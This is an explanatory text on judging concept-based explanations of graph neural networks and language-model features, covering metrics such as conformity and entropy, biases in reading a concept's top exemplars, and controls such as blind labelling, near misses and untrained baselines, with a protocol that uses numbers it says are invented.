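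For the concept with 60, 25, 9 and 6 exemplars, the curve is a staircase. Conformity is 100 per cent up to t = 6 per cent, then 94 per cent up to 9, 85 per cent up to 25, 60 per cent up to 60, and 0 beyond that. The area under the curve is a useful summary. A type with share p adds p to conformity at every threshold up to p, so it adds p × p to the area:

area = p₁² + p₂² + …

This is also the probability that two exemplars drawn at random with replacement are of the same type. Ecologists call it Simpson's index and use it to measure species diversity.

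Entropy is another option that requires no threshold:

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

Entropy is 0 if all of a concept's exemplars are of one type and increases as they spread over more types. Magister and colleagues already use entropy in training to encourage their network to use all its clusters. Applying it to the types within a concept is a new suggestion, and here a low value is better.

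A third possibility is to use the share of the most common type. Azzolin and colleagues do this in their version of purity, with labels in place of isomorphic subgraphs, and Jedryszek and Crook measure how often a feature responds to its most common amino acid.

| Types in the concept | Conformity at t = 10% | Area under the curve | Entropy (bits) | Most common type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60, 25, 9 and 6 exemplars | 85% | 43.4% | 1.50 | 60% |
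| 60, 25, 10 and 5 exemplars | 95% | 43.5% | 1.49 | 60% |
| Ten equally common types | 100% | 10.0% | 3.32 | 10% |
| Eleven equally common types | 0% | 9.1% | 3.46 | 9.1% |
| Two equally common types | 100% | 50.0% | 1.00 | 50% |

All three alternatives avoid the sudden jumps and don't give a perfect score to a mixture of two types. But they would still rate the circles as very noisy and DiffPool's second step as perfect, because they depend only on how many exemplars are isomorphic. They also treat two nearly identical types the same as two unrelated ones. Merging such similar types before counting, as Jürß and colleagues do for their charts, would help, but it might also merge types whose small difference matters.

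To find out whether a difference matters, one has to measure its effect on the output. Yeh and colleagues do this for whole concepts with ConceptSHAP. A similar test for single exemplars, again a new suggestion, would replace an exemplar's activations with the average for its concept and measure how much the output changes. If the output hardly changes, the exemplar has nearly the same effect as the average, even if it looks odd. Kůr and colleagues make the same replacement for k-means when they compute fidelity error, but they average the result over all inputs.

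This would stop the circles from being counted as noise, because their activations are identical. It would also reveal rare exemplars that determine a prediction. For example, if the six exemplars of the rarest type each change the predicted probability by 0.5 and the other 94 each change it by 0.01, the six account for 3.0 of a total change of 3.94, or 76 per cent. Conformity at t = 10 per cent nevertheless treats them as noise.

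The test needs an extra run of part of the model for every exemplar, and an average of several activations may be unlike anything the network normally computes. The result also depends on how one defines the effect. In the film reviews that Yeh and colleagues studied, one concept consists of blunt criticism and another of milder complaints. Adding phrases from the blunt concept to the reviews lowered the average prediction from 0.516 to 0.103, while phrases from the milder one lowered it only to 0.364. The milder concept nevertheless has a slightly higher ConceptSHAP score, 0.306 against 0.280. Yeh and colleagues suggest that it helps with weakly negative reviews, which the blunt concept may not explain.

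Combining effect and noise into one number would be a mistake. Quirke and colleagues grouped features by how well a language model could interpret them, switched off one group at a time and measured how much worse the original model became at predicting text. Apart from two groups with very high scores, the damage was nearly the same whether the features were easy or hard to interpret.

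## What a person learns from a concept's examples

A program can compute completeness, purity and conformity without anyone knowing what the concepts are. To find out what a concept is, a person has to look at its examples, describe what they have in common, and check whether the description is right.

### The steps of an inspection

The procedure below combines steps used by Magister and colleagues, Jürß and colleagues, and Yeh and colleagues. None of the three groups carried out every step.

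1. Choose the exemplars. GCExplainer's users see the five nearest to the cluster's centre, while HELP's charts contain random examples of each type. A biased choice can mislead the viewer.
2. Display them with enough context. HELP draws the merged nodes in solid colours and their surroundings faintly, so that the viewer sees both what belongs to the concept and where it sits in the graph.
3. Group them by type. In HELP's charts, each concept is a bar with one segment for each type of subgraph, and longer segments stand for more common types.
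4. Propose a description, such as "nitro group". Jürß and colleagues wrote theirs by hand from the charts.
5. Look for cases that break the description. These may be exemplars that do not fit it, or inputs that fit it but belong to another concept.
6. Compare the description with what experts know about the subject.
7. Check the description against the model's behaviour, by changing an input in a way that should change the prediction if the description is right.

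The last step follows the principle in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do with related inputs. The paper is about language models that explain their own answers, but the principle applies equally well to concepts.

A description can fit every exemplar and still be wrong about the model. *GNNInterpreter* (2022) generates graphs that are typical of a class according to the network, and one of its classes was a shape called House-X. The researchers wrote a rule based on what the generated graph and the real House-X had in common, and found nine shapes that satisfy it. Only one of them is a House-X, but the network was highly likely to classify any of the nine as one. Someone who looked only at real examples would have named the shape correctly without noticing that the network was also likely to classify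 eight other shapes as House-X.

### HELP's concepts for nested shapes

Jürß and colleagues began their inspection with the dataset of nested shapes because they knew roughly which concepts to expect there. Each graph is a large shape whose corners are themselves small shapes. For example, a large house may have two triangles, a small house and two fully connected pentagons at its five corners. The network must predict the large shape and which small shapes occur in it. Nodes of a different colour separate the small shapes, partly because HELP might otherwise merge neighbouring ones into concepts that are harder to interpret, but real data rarely have such separators.

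They found that the same subgraph can belong to different concepts. The body of a pentagon falls into one concept or another depending on the pentagon's degree, which is the number of small shapes it is connected to. The degree helps to identify the large shape it is part of, because every corner of a large triangle has two neighbours, while two corners of a large house have three. "Body of a pentagon" would therefore be a poor description of either concept, although it fits all the exemplars of both.

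Magister and colleagues noticed something similar in BA-Shapes, where each house is attached to a base graph by a single edge. Several of GCExplainer's concepts show the same house, but the attaching edge is on the near side of the clustered node in one and on the far side in another.

Jürß and colleagues attribute such splits to differences in how the parts affect the outcome. This is plausible for the pentagons, but they also acknowledge that k-means can split a concept unnecessarily. If the number of clusters is set too high, houses with one neighbour and houses with two may become separate concepts even though the prediction does not depend on the difference. A viewer can see a split in the drawings but cannot tell from them whether it affects the prediction.

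The concepts from HELP's later steps can be narrower or broader than the earlier ones. "Centre of a house" splits into the centres of houses with two neighbours and of houses with three, presumably because the layers in between have brought in information from further away. Other concepts, such as "at least two neighbouring houses", combine several earlier ones. Someone who inspected only the concepts from the first step would not learn that the network also groups houses by what is next to them.

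### Concepts that mean "either this or that"

HELP's mixed concept for the nested shapes contains both the centre of a house and the body of a pentagon of degree 3. Jürß and colleagues suggest reading it as "either the first or the second" and argue that the perfect completeness justifies this.

The two subgraphs cannot have the same effect in general, because the correct answer includes the set of small shapes in the graph, and replacing the only house with a pentagon changes that set. The decision tree must therefore use other concepts to determine whether a graph contains a house or a pentagon, and it may not need the mixed concept at all. Suppose that every house also produces a "roof" concept and pentagons never do. The tree could then use the roof concept instead, and completeness would stay at 100 per cent whatever the mixed concept contained.

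A simple test could show whether the tree needs the mixed concept: remove it from the counts and train the tree again. Jürß and colleagues did not report this test. If completeness stays the same, the tree does not need the concept, and "house centre or pentagon body" is only a list of what ended up in one cluster. If completeness falls, the concept carries information that the others lack, perhaps about the number of neighbours.

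Even then, the result would apply only to the tree, which predicts the true label. HELP's later layers receive more than the concept counts, so the network may be able to distinguish a house from a pentagon where the tree cannot. To test whether the two are alternatives for the network, one would have to swap them, keep the rest of the graph unchanged, and see whether the relevant part of the output changes.

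Some disjunctions would pass this test easily. "Three, four or five carbon atoms in a row" is a good explanation if lengthening the chain leaves the prediction unchanged. Its examples also follow a rule, "a carbon chain", from which a person can work out that a chain of six probably belongs too. The nine shapes that the network accepts as House-X also seem unrelated until a person knows the rule they all satisfy. "House centre or pentagon body" has no such rule, so a person who has learned it still cannot say whether the centre of a grid would belong.

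Alternatives that look nothing alike can still explain a prediction if they play the same part in it. *Model-Level GNN Explanations via Rule-to-Graph Readout for Logit Reconstruction* (Lu, Mills and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea in a method called TreeX, which finds subgraph concepts in a trained graph network and combines them into rules. "Or" joins different ways to meet one requirement, and "and" joins the requirements. A rule for mutagenic molecules might be "(nitro group or amino group) and aromatic ring". The "or" is informative here because the rule includes what either group has to be combined with.

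Lu and colleagues tested their rules by removing one at a time and recomputing the scores of all classes. They found that the most important active rules raised the score of the predicted class and lowered the others. However, they removed the rules from their reconstruction of the network, not from the network itself, and removing a whole rule does not show whether the alternatives inside it are interchangeable. Training selects the alternatives because they help separate the classes, so a rule could join unrelated concepts with "or".

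### Agreement with chemists

HELP's first-level concepts for Mutagenicity include the nitro groups and aromatic rings that chemists would expect, as well as hydroxy groups (an oxygen and a hydrogen atom) and a concept for hydrogen atoms that Jürß and colleagues call "most likely irrelevant". Other researchers use chemical knowledge to define the correct explanations for this dataset. In *NICE* (2026), for example, the correct explanation of a mutagenic molecule is its nitro and amino groups.

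The match is not trivial, because when Magister and colleagues inspected GCExplainer's concepts for the same dataset, they found a nitro group in only one of the subgraphs shown. Rings appeared in three concepts, one with examples from both classes, one with examples from only the first class, and one with examples from only the second. Their network had an accuracy of 86.9 per cent, compared with 77.0 per cent for HELP, so it seems unlikely to have learned less about nitro groups. The clustering or the drawings probably made them hard to see, and Magister and colleagues suggest that better settings for both might help.

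HELP's match with chemistry shows that its clustering has isolated a group that chemists recognise and a person can name, but it does not show that the network relies on nitro groups. *L2XGNN* (2022) distinguishes accurate explanations, which identify the part of the input responsible for the true label, from faithful ones, which identify what causes the network's prediction. Agreement with chemists is evidence of accuracy, but a network could get many molecules right by relying on atoms that usually occur alongside nitro groups. *BAGEL* (2022), a benchmark for graph explanations, warns that it is not always clear whether a model used the supposedly correct explanation.

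These two properties are easy to confuse. *Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2026) compares several methods that highlight parts of a molecule, and criticises one because it "wrongly identifies the nitrogen atom as mutagenic". This is an error about chemistry, but the method would still be right about the network if the network relied on the nitrogen atom.

The paper also counts as an error a method's treatment of a carbon atom or a carbon–nitrogen bond in one mutagenic molecule as evidence against mutagenicity. In a non-mutagenic molecule, however, the paper accepts the same kind of bond as such evidence because the bond is chemically stable. Both judgements may be correct, since a bond can behave differently in different surroundings. But if chemistry can support either reading, we can't use it to determine which one the network follows.

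A description that agrees with chemistry may also be too coarse. *Faithful, Sufficient and Understandable* (2026) presents a method that changes a molecule into a similar one of the opposite class. In one example, it moved a nitro group from an aromatic ring to another position, and the result counted as non-mutagenic. In another, it replaced the nitro group with SO₂. The first example suggests that "nitro group on an aromatic ring" is a better description than "nitro group". One could make the same two changes to molecules and run them through HELP's network to see which description fits its predictions.

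On BBBP, the concepts that Jürß and colleagues call important are aromatic rings, oxygen atoms, three kinds of nitrogen atom, and three kinds of carbon atom close to these. According to the chemical literature, all of them strongly influence whether a molecule passes into the brain. But they make up a large part of a typical drug molecule, and it is hard to think of a concept that would have failed this comparison. The network also receives each atom's type as input, so even with random weights its activations would probably cluster oxygen and nitrogen atoms. Atom types alone are almost as complete as HELP's concepts. Agreement with the literature is therefore much weaker evidence on BBBP than on Mutagenicity, where a nitro group is a specific combination of three atoms.

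HELP's concepts for the Reddit threads fall into two groups that Jürß and colleagues expected from earlier work. One group has tree-like structures with few neighbours, which suggest a discussion, and the other has one central user with many replies, which suggests questions and answers. GCExplainer's concepts for these threads were harder to tell apart. Two looked so similar that Magister and colleagues used the class label printed above each drawing to distinguish them. This reading is circular, because the concepts were supposed to explain how the network arrives at the class.

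HELP has an advantage over GCExplainer here because its clusters determine which nodes merge, and so are part of the computation that leads to the prediction. But a person's description of a cluster can still be wrong. Being part of the computation may not even be enough to make an explanation faithful, since *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?* (2023) found that graph networks designed to explain themselves gave imperfectly faithful explanations, which were less faithful on some tasks than on others.

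Outside artificial data, there is rarely a known correct explanation to check against, as *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) points out, so researchers often compare concepts with expert knowledge instead. Jürß and colleagues hope that HELP will lead to new insights in less-studied fields, but experts there cannot yet say which concepts are right. A surprising concept could be a discovery, a fault in the network or a fault in the clustering, and only experiments on both the network and the subject itself could show which.

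### Four concepts in film reviews

Language has no exact test of sameness like isomorphism, so a person who inspects text concepts has to judge for herself how similar the phrases are. In the film-review classifier that Yeh and colleagues studied, for example, the four concepts have a completeness of 0.97, and each exemplar is a run of about ten consecutive words from a review on the film website IMDB. To help name the concepts, Yeh and colleagues also counted the most frequent words in the 500 phrases nearest to each one, leaving out very common words such as "the".

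They then tested the concepts on the model by adding five phrases to the end of every test review, chosen at random from the 500 nearest to one concept. They recorded the average prediction, where 0 is negative and 1 is positive. Without any added phrases, the average was 0.516.

| Concept | Most frequent words (occurrences) | Average prediction with added phrases | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | worst (168), ever (69), movie (61) | 0.103 | −0.413 |
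| 2 | not (58), movie (39), make (25) | 0.364 | −0.152 |
| 3 | movies (19), like (18), see (16) | 0.594 | +0.078 |
| 4 | excellent (50), film (25), perfectly (19) | 0.678 | +0.162 |

The first two concepts, blunt criticism and milder complaint, are fairly easy to name, as is the fourth, strong praise. In each case the prediction moved in the direction the name suggests.

The third concept is much harder to interpret. Its most frequent word occurs only 19 times in 500 phrases, compared with 168 times for the first concept. Yeh and colleagues write that it seems to discuss the plot without openly praising or criticising the film. One exemplar, about a character called Marie who has a crush on someone, fits this well. But five of the seven exemplars they print mention other films or films in general, including *Return of the Jedi*, "most sequels" and "cinema of today", so one could just as well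 call the concept "comparison with other films". Another possible name is "mild approval", because "like", "love" and "good" are among the most frequent words.

Adding the phrases does not show which name is right. It raised the average prediction by 0.078, which fits mild approval best, but reviewers who retell the plot or mention other films may also tend to like the film, and the network could have learned that. Yeh and colleagues do not report the effect of adding five random phrases from the reviews. Any added text might shift the average a little, so a change this small is difficult to interpret without that comparison. The drop of 0.413 for the first concept is too large to raise the same doubt.

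The test also uses the concept's own exemplars, so it shows how those phrases affect the model but doesn't check the concept's name. Testing a name would require writing new phrases that fit it. For the third concept, three possible names could be tested with neutral sentences about a plot, neutral sentences about other films, and mildly approving sentences about neither. If only one set activated the concept and raised the prediction, the name it was written to fit would be the best of the three. If all three sets did, the concept would be another case of "either this or that".

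The completeness score of 0.97 applies to the four concepts together, so a reader who understands only three of them does not understand 97 per cent of what the model does. The third concept contributes more to the total than the fourth (ConceptSHAP values of 0.174 and 0.141), although the praise in the fourth is far easier to recognise.

### What inspection finds that the scores miss

None of the scores measures what a concept is about, so two methods can have almost the same scores but find completely different concepts. For BA-Shapes, Magister and colleagues listed eight concepts they expected to find, such as the roof of a house or a bottom node on the side away from the base graph. They counted how many of these appeared in the drawings for k-means and for hierarchical clustering, which repeatedly joins the most similar clusters. The results for the layer they number 3 were as follows.

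| Clustering | Completeness (target: true label) | Purity (0 is best) | Expected concepts found |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-means | 0.964 | 3.500 | 5 of 8 |
| Hierarchical | 0.949 | 3.375 | 0 of 8 |

Hierarchical clustering scored slightly worse than k-means on completeness and slightly better on purity, but it recovered none of the expected concepts. The drawings showed that it had grouped nodes from the same house, whereas k-means had grouped nodes with the same position in different houses. A person can learn about one particular house from a cluster of its nodes, but not about houses in general. The two methods used different numbers of clusters, which may explain some of the difference but is unlikely to explain why hierarchical clustering found no expected concepts in any layer.

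On BA-Grid, hierarchical clustering reached a perfect completeness score of 1.000. Magister and colleagues could not use purity to find problems with the concepts because the examples were too large to compare. They rejected the concepts after seeing that the drawings within a cluster did not match.

Inspection can also help explain a low score. Magister and colleagues attribute the low completeness for BA-Community mainly to the base graphs taking up a large number of clusters. In the drawings, they also noticed a concept that contained both the top and the bottom nodes of houses. The network has to put these nodes in different classes, so they suspect that it does not separate them clearly.

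Someone who knows the subject will notice further faults in the examples. *LogicXGNN* (2025) reports an attempt to reproduce the method of Azzolin and colleagues, which combines graph concepts into logical formulas. The formulas' fidelity, meaning their agreement with the network's predictions, was close to the published values and stable across random seeds. But the subgraphs offered as explanations varied considerably between seeds, and many of those for the molecule datasets were chemically invalid.

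## How examples mislead, and what controls help

People who inspect a concept usually see only a few of its examples, often those that fit it best. GCExplainer draws the five nodes nearest to a cluster's centre, ACE keeps the 40 nearest patches, and researchers who study language models often read the ten or so texts that activate a neuron most. A description based on these examples may not hold for the rest, and the person who writes it may see a pattern that isn't there.

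### The strongest exemplars

Suppose a feature in an image classifier has an activation of 2 for any white lettering on dark paint, and 3 if the lettering is on a police van. The strongest exemplars then all show police vans, so a viewer names the feature "police logo". She never sees that lettering on a delivery van also activates it, at two thirds of the maximum. Looking at more of the strongest exemplars may not help, because if the data contain 500 images of police vans with such lettering, those will be the top 500 exemplars.

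*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) describes a severe case of this selection bias. BERT is an early language model whose final layer represents a sentence by 768 numbers. The researchers looked for the sentences that most activated one neuron in this layer, number 221, in text from different sources. The top questions from the website Quora asked about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia began with dates and reported historical events, while those from novels described people taking things out of pockets, coats and briefcases. Each set suggests a clear but different meaning for the neuron.

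To find out how common this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues used 624,712 sentences from four collections of text. Two annotators looked at each set of ten sentences and noted any pattern. The ten were either those that most strongly activated a neuron, those that most strongly activated a random direction (a randomly weighted mix of all the neurons), or random sentences. Annotators knew which collection the sentences came from but not how they had been chosen.

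| Ten sentences shown | Sets | Both found a pattern | Only one did | Neither did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% | 12% |
| Strongest for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% | 0% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% | 48% |

The sentences that activated a direction most strongly clearly had more in common than random ones. But random directions produced patterns as often as neurons did, so a pattern in the top ten sentences is no evidence that the direction has a special role in the network. The patterns also changed with the text. Annotators noted an average of 2.5 different patterns per neuron across the four collections.

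Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this mainly to the geometry of the activations. Each collection of sentences occupies its own region of the space, and sentences on similar subjects lie close together within that region. The sentences farthest out in any direction therefore tend to be neighbours and share a subject, even when the direction has nothing to do with that subject.

Some directions have a more stable meaning. Bolukbasi and colleagues tested whether a word became steadily more or less frequent as a neuron's activation rose. In a single collection, this was true of 23 to 30 per cent of all neuron-word pairs, compared with 1.7 per cent expected by chance. It was true in all four collections for 1.9 per cent of pairs, also far more than chance would produce. But they found these trends by counting words over the whole range of activation, and argue that the trends would be hard to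 spot in the ten sentences with the highest activation.

Researchers developed sparse autoencoders partly to find directions with a single meaning. Their features do better at this, but texts that activate a feature strongly still differ from those that activate it weakly. Paulo and Belrose tried to identify which of five texts did not activate a feature. They were more accurate when the other four activated it strongly than when they activated it weakly, even though they could not see the activation strengths. For the most interpretable features, accuracy stayed above 75 per cent even at the weakest activations.

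Paulo and Belrose also tried a version in which all five texts activate the feature, and the judge must pick out the one that does so at a different strength. If strength made no difference to the kind of text, the judge could only guess and would be right 20 per cent of the time. The language model Llama 3.1 70B was right 51 per cent of the time when four texts came from the strongest tenth of activations and one from the weakest. It was right only about 13 per cent of the time with one strong text among four weak ones, perhaps because the strong text looked like the best example of the pattern. So the strongest texts often share something that the weakest lack. For some features the difference may be only one of degree, as between strong and mild praise, but they found no clear evidence that this is true of most features.

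### What exemplars cannot show

Even a fair sample of exemplars leaves out every input outside the concept. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) illustrates this with a neuron that is active only for pets and a dataset of six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A person who sees only the three exemplars, the dogs and the cat, might call the concept "animal", and every exemplar would fit.

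| Description | Exemplars that fit it | Matching pictures that are exemplars | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 67% | 100% | 67% |
| Pet | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Animal | 100% | 50% | 50% |

The overlap is the number of pictures that both fit the description and activate the neuron, divided by the number that do at least one of the two. By this measure, "pet" is the best description. In the most common test with people, however, participants see only pictures that strongly activate the neuron and judge whether a description fits them, which measures only the first column. A vague enough description can always pass that test. Oikarinen and colleagues examined 18 measures for judging descriptions by making correct descriptions too narrow or too broad. They found only five measures that reliably gave lower scores in both cases.

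A description can also be a fair summary of the exemplars even though the concept is inactive on some similar texts. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) gave a language model 15 short texts that activate a feature, asked it for ten new ones of the same kind, and counted how many of those activated the feature. Of 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 out of 1 on an automatic test of interpretability, 82 were active on half of the new texts or fewer, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Someone who had learned such a feature from its exemplars would often expect it to be active when it wasn't.

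The new texts might have been poor imitations. To check, Tian and colleagues asked people to compare individual texts with a feature's exemplars, without telling them where the texts came from. The raters judged 79 per cent of the texts that had failed to activate the feature "indistinguishable" from the exemplars, compared with 83 per cent of genuine exemplars. They rated every text written for a different feature as unrelated or only weakly related, so they were not approving everything.

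One known cause of such gaps is that a general feature, such as "maths", can stay inactive when a more specific one, such as "algebra", is active. The true share of features with gaps may well be higher than 6 per cent (82 of 1,347), because Tian and colleagues left out rare features and those that often failed to respond to shortened versions of their own exemplars.

### Readers who find what they expect

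In the BERT experiment, at least one of the two annotators saw a pattern in 15 of the 29 sets of random sentences. Annotators also differed in how readily they saw patterns. One recorded 23 patterns in 40 annotations, and another recorded 40 patterns in 25 annotations. Bolukbasi and colleagues suspect that some patterns came more from an annotator's imagination than from the sentences.

Expectations can mislead a whole field in the same way. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, discuss saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that supposedly matter most for a prediction. In one experiment, many of these methods produced almost the same map after researchers replaced all the network's weights with random ones. The maps often looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces the outlines in an image without using the network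 at all. Outlines look meaningful to people, so a viewer who sees the outline of a cat may think she has learned how the network recognises cats.

This preference for the familiar can also distort comparisons between methods. Suppose a network recognises police vans by a pattern of reflections on their paint. One method returns this pattern, and another returns "blue lights", which usually appear in the same pictures. Most people would find "blue lights" easier to understand and might well prefer the second method, although it is wrong about the network. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) cites this kind of bias as an argument against relying on user studies. People tend to favour simple explanations close to what they expected, which disadvantages methods that describe the network more accurately.

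The bias is stronger when researchers use inspection to choose their settings. Magister and colleagues chose a radius of two steps for GCExplainer partly because the drawings then showed whole houses, the shape they had hoped to find. This is a sensible way to make drawings readable, but it makes the houses weak evidence that the method finds what the network has learned.

### Two critiques of evidence from examples

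Leavitt and Morcos argue that researchers too often assume that a method reflects meaningful properties of the network and that the examples they show are typical. Looking at pictures can "serve as a Rorschach test for a researcher", and it makes cherry-picking easy, even by accident. A striking picture may also make people feel they understand, whether or not the picture is accurate.

Their remedy is to state hypotheses that an experiment could refute. "Feature-selective neurons are the foundation of the network" is too vague to test. "We should find feature-selective neurons" is testable but weak, because such neurons could exist without mattering. A strong version is that switching off neurons selective for curves will lower accuracy on round objects, and that the drop will be larger for more selective neurons. It also includes a rival hypothesis, that the network relies on directions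 spread over many neurons, and the result that would favour it.

By this standard, "concept 1 represents the nitro group" is a weak hypothesis, since a person can usually find some nitro groups in the drawings and overlook the rest. A stronger hypothesis would specify which fragments belong to the concept, which similar ones do not, and what happens to the model's prediction when a chemist removes the group from a molecule. Leavitt and Morcos still regard intuition as the natural starting point for such hypotheses.

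*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) finds that methods which intervene on a network come closer to producing properly falsifiable hypotheses, though these hypotheses are still only weakly to moderately falsifiable. A properly falsifiable claim would need a stable unit to intervene on, predictable effects, and clear criteria for success or failure.

Nauta and colleagues reviewed how researchers tested their explanations in 312 papers from twelve leading conferences between 2014 and 2020, each of which introduced a new explanation method. In 33 per cent of the papers, the only evidence was a set of examples. Another 58 per cent included some quantitative evaluation, and 22 per cent included a study with users; a paper could include both. Only 23 per cent of the user studies, or about one in twenty of all the papers, involved experts in the field of application. The share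 of papers with examples alone fell over the years, but the share with user studies stayed at around 20 per cent.

The review is several years old, and it skipped appendices, where researchers sometimes put their user studies. It's also hard to tell from its main categories whether anyone tested the descriptions people gave to concepts. A paper can report several scores and still rely on the researchers' impressions of what the concepts mean.

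### How HELP's inspection was done

For example, Jürß and colleagues report completeness and conformity for HELP, so their paper would not be among the 33 per cent, but neither score measures whether their descriptions are right.

They avoided the worst form of selection bias by illustrating each type of subgraph in their charts with random examples. A viewer can quickly see from these charts that a concept is mixed, which is easy to miss in GCExplainer's five drawings.

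The descriptions are less well supported. Jürß and colleagues wrote them by hand from these charts, knowing which method had produced the concepts and, for the nested shapes, roughly which concepts to expect. They did not test the descriptions on new exemplars or report whether a second person would have written the same ones. They also ran no user study, although they say HELP's concepts are "significantly easier to fully understand" than earlier ones.

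For the two molecule datasets, the researchers worked from charts in which they had merged small groups of exemplars into larger ones. Merging can hide exceptions that would show a description to be too broad or too narrow. Suppose a concept contains 900 plain nitro groups and 100 with an extra carbon atom attached. After merging, all 1,000 appear as nitro groups, so someone reading the chart would have no reason to ask whether the extra carbon matters.

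The paper's main text also discusses only some of the concepts. For Mutagenicity, it names four first-level concepts, although the network can form up to 20. The appendix shows the others, but the discussion naturally favours concepts that are easy to name.

The descriptions may still be right. These doubts matter less for a nitro group, which is hard to mistake for anything else, than for loosely defined concepts, such as the structures in Reddit threads that supposedly indicate a discussion.

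### Controls

Each of these problems has a fairly simple control.

| Problem | Control |
|---|---|
| The strongest exemplars share a property that others lack | Show random exemplars and some with low activation |
| The pattern exists only in one collection of data | Repeat the inspection with data from another source |
| The description also fits inputs outside the concept | Include near misses |
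| Labellers find what they expect | Hide the method from them and mix in random sets |
| The pattern is one person's idea | Have a second person label the concept independently |
| The description fits only the exemplars it came from | Use it to predict which new inputs belong |
| The pattern comes from the data, not from training | Repeat everything with an untrained network |

Random exemplars are a good start, but a small sample often misses rare types. If a type makes up 5 per cent of a concept, ten random exemplars have a 60 per cent chance of containing none of it. A 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one requires 59 exemplars, or 299 if the type makes up only 1 per cent. Deliberately adding exemplars with low activation, or sorting exemplars by type as HELP does, requires much less inspection.

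Near misses are inputs that resemble the exemplars but do not belong to the concept. For a nitro group, the carbon and two oxygens of a carboxyl group would be a near miss. *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize!* (2016), by Kim, Khanna and Koyejo, proposes a related method for datasets, which adds "criticisms" to the typical examples. Criticisms are data points that the typical examples represent badly. A viewer needs both criticisms and near misses to see how varied a group is and where it ends.

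Blind labelling works best when some of the sets contain no concept, as in the BERT experiment. The more patterns a person reports in these random sets, the less their labels for the other sets can be trusted. A second labeller helps to catch associations that only the first would make. Paulo and Belrose found that two people's scores for the same features had a correlation of 0.87, although each person saw only three to five tests per feature. But two labellers can share a mistaken expectation, particularly if both helped to develop the method.

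Testing a description on new inputs is harder when the concept is rare. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) found in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* that online workers were wrong about 13 per cent of the time when asked whether a picture showed something as simple as a lizard. If 100 of 10,000 pictures show a lizard, a worker with this error rate would correctly mark 87 of them but also mark 1,287 pictures without one, so about 94 per cent of the marked pictures would be mistakes.

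Asking several people to rate each picture helps. If errors are independent and 1 per cent of pictures show a lizard, a picture that three workers all mark has about a 75 per cent chance of showing one. The researchers combine ratings by calculating this kind of probability instead of taking a majority vote. They also save money by choosing mainly pictures with a strong activation or a likely match to the description, and then correcting for the uneven sampling. Together, these steps reduced the estimated cost of their study from 108,000 dollars to 720 dollars.

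An untrained network is a useful baseline because some patterns, such as a cluster of oxygen atoms, can come from the input alone. If the untrained network's concepts are as easy to describe as the trained network's, the descriptions are weak evidence of what the trained network has learned.

Researchers should also settle the details of a test before they see the results, because they may be tempted to change them after a disappointing one. Jedryszek and Crook report that the group of features they studied was not their first choice. An earlier comparison of the most and least reproducible features had found no difference, because it covered very active features, almost none of which were clearly interpretable. That is a good reason to study a different group, but readers can judge it only because the paper mentions the earlier comparison. The pass mark matters too. Jedryszek and Crook required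 50 per cent correct answers in a test where guessing gives 20 per cent. With 24 trials, the fewest for any feature, someone who guessed would reach this about once in a thousand attempts. Nine correct answers would have been enough for significance at the usual 5 per cent level.

### An illustrative protocol for one concept

The protocol below applies these controls to one concept, using invented numbers. Suppose HELP has found a concept with 1,000 exemplars in a set of molecules.

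1. **Preparation.** Before anyone looks at the concept, the researchers divide its exemplars at random into 600 for writing a description, 200 for a first test and 200 for a second. They set the pass mark at 80 per cent.
2. **Labelling.** Two chemists who did not work on HELP each see 60 drawings, 40 of them random and 20 from the tenth of the exemplars farthest from the cluster's centre. They also label ten clusters from an untrained copy of the network and ten random collections of fragments, without knowing which is which. Both describe the concept as "nitro group". Each reports a pattern in only one of the random collections.
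3. **First test.** A third chemist receives the description and 80 new drawings in random order. Half are exemplars, and half are near misses, fragments from other concepts that are at most two edits away from a common exemplar. She accepts 38 of the 40 exemplars but also 18 of the near misses, so she is right 60 times out of 80, or 75 per cent. The description fails.
4. **Revision.** The 18 near misses turn out to be nitro groups attached to carbon chains, which HELP has put in a different concept. The first two chemists change the description to "nitro group on an aromatic ring".
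5. **Second test.** A fourth chemist tries the new description on 80 fresh drawings. She accepts 36 of the 40 exemplars and 4 of the near misses, so she is right 72 times, or 90 per cent. With 80 drawings, the margin of error runs from about 81 to 95 per cent, just above the pass mark.
6. **Baseline.** Other chemists test the descriptions of the untrained network's ten clusters in the same way. The median score is 68 per cent and the best is 79.
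7. **Effect on the prediction.** The researchers predict that replacing the nitro group with a hydrogen atom will lower the probability of "mutagenic" by at least 0.1 in 40 out of 50 molecules. It does so in 43. Replacing another group of similar size in the same molecules has this effect in only 9.

The first description would have passed an ordinary inspection, because it fits 95 per cent of the exemplars in the first test. Only the near misses show that it is too broad. The revised description needs to be tested on new drawings because the chemists wrote it to fix mistakes on the old ones.

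The description may still be weaker for some exemplars than the overall score suggests. Suppose 10 of the 40 exemplars in the second test came from the outermost tenth of the cluster, and the fourth chemist accepted 7 of these and 29 of the other 30. The description would be reliable for typical exemplars but doubtful for those at the edge of the cluster, although ten drawings are too few to say how doubtful. If the concept had passed every step except the last, people would understand what it responds to but have little reason to use it to explain the network's predictions.

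## Testing understanding with human participants

Jürß and colleagues give a short argument for inspecting concepts instead of relying on scores. It seems to need three premises, of which they state only the second:

1. A discovered concept is useful only if people understand it.
2. Human understanding is highly subjective.
3. Metrics capture little of what is subjective.

They conclude that metrics give limited insight into the usefulness of concepts, and that someone has to look at them. One could draw any of three conclusions from this argument:

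- Completeness alone cannot show that people understand a concept.
- No automatic metric that exists today can show it.
- No measurement of any kind could show it.

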